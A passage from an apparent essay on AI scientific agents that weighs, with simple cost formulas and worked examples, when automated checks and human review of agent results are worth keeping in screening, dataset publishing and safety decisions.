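where w gives more weight to more precise measurements. A lower score means a closer fit, but a wrong crystal structure can fit well too, especially if it has many adjustable parameters. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) reports that experts therefore rely on looking at the fitted pattern and do not accept a refinement on R_wp alone. The Rongzai agent also works with specialist knowledge and an established refinement program, so its success doesn't show that a model can do without them.

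Other current models still make errors that specialized checks can catch. Given a simple prompt, GPT-6 Astra missed details that DeMARS handles. GPT-6.1 Terra set up the wrong problem in 30% of its runnable MOOSE files, although it was not using extended reasoning. In mathematics, where models have advanced fastest, a strict check is part of the method. Medvedev and colleagues note that OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs when it released hundreds of new results in October 2026.

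Lim and colleagues expect stronger models to shorten the development of agentic programs while leaving the need for tests. That seems right for now, but a stronger model can make a particular gate not worth keeping. Suppose a share p of runs is correct, a wrong delivered result costs L and a correct one is worth B. A gate with detection rate d and false rejection rate f is worth using if

(1 − p)dL > pfB.

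Suppose a gate detects 90% of wrong results and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 80% of runs are correct, the gate is worth using whenever L is more than 0.22 times B. If a better model raises that to 99% and the gate's rates stay the same, L must be more than 5.5 times B. Developers could then drop the gate for a rough screening task but should keep it where a wrong result is much more harmful.

### When human review is worth its cost

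A similar calculation applies to people. If a share q of delivered results is wrong, a reviewer catches a share r of those, and each review costs c, then reviewing every result is worthwhile if

qrL > c.

Suppose 2.6% of delivered results are wrong, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review takes 15 minutes. Review saves time overall if a wrong result wastes more than about 19 hours. If the reviewer catches only a tenth, the figure rises to 96 hours. (This ignores correct results that the reviewer rejects by mistake.)

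| Use | Typical harm from a wrong result | Useful human review | When review becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening candidates | A wasted experiment or a missed material | Expert check of the shortlist and a sample of the rejects | One person skims thousands of candidates |
| Publishing a dataset | Errors spread into other people's work | Check of definitions and labels, and an audit of a random sample | The reviewer sees only entries the program flagged |
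| Informing a safety decision | Injury or environmental damage | Independent check of the assumptions and critical numbers | The reviewer sees only plots and a list of passed gates |

Screening can tolerate the most error because an experiment follows. Most of the 34 predicted compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried did not form as predicted, so a few more errors from a program would change little. Checking the shortlist is still worthwhile because experiments are expensive. A person should also look at some of the rejects, because good candidates that the program wrongly rejects will not be tested.

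A dataset needs more care because its users may never repeat the calculations. If 2.6% of 100,000 entries are wrong, the dataset contains 2,600 errors. Reviewing every entry at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 300 would take 75 hours and give a useful estimate of the error rate. People should also check what the labels mean. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures, labeled one known compound "theoretical". An ordered structure from DeMARS needs to be labeled as representing a disordered crystal, or another program might classify it as a new compound.

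A safety decision calls for the review that Medvedev and colleagues recommend, because there are few runs and an error could be disastrous. Before anyone uses a simulation to set the injection pressure at a carbon dioxide storage site, an engineer should confirm the assumptions about the rock and calculate the pressure limit separately. The engineer also needs enough time and the authority to reject the result. Signing off on the basis of the program's own plots adds almost nothing, because the plots still look normal after a silent failure.

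Developers can check whether a review has become a formality by mixing results with known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches. This gives them a measurement of r, and they would measure a gate's detection rate in much the same way.
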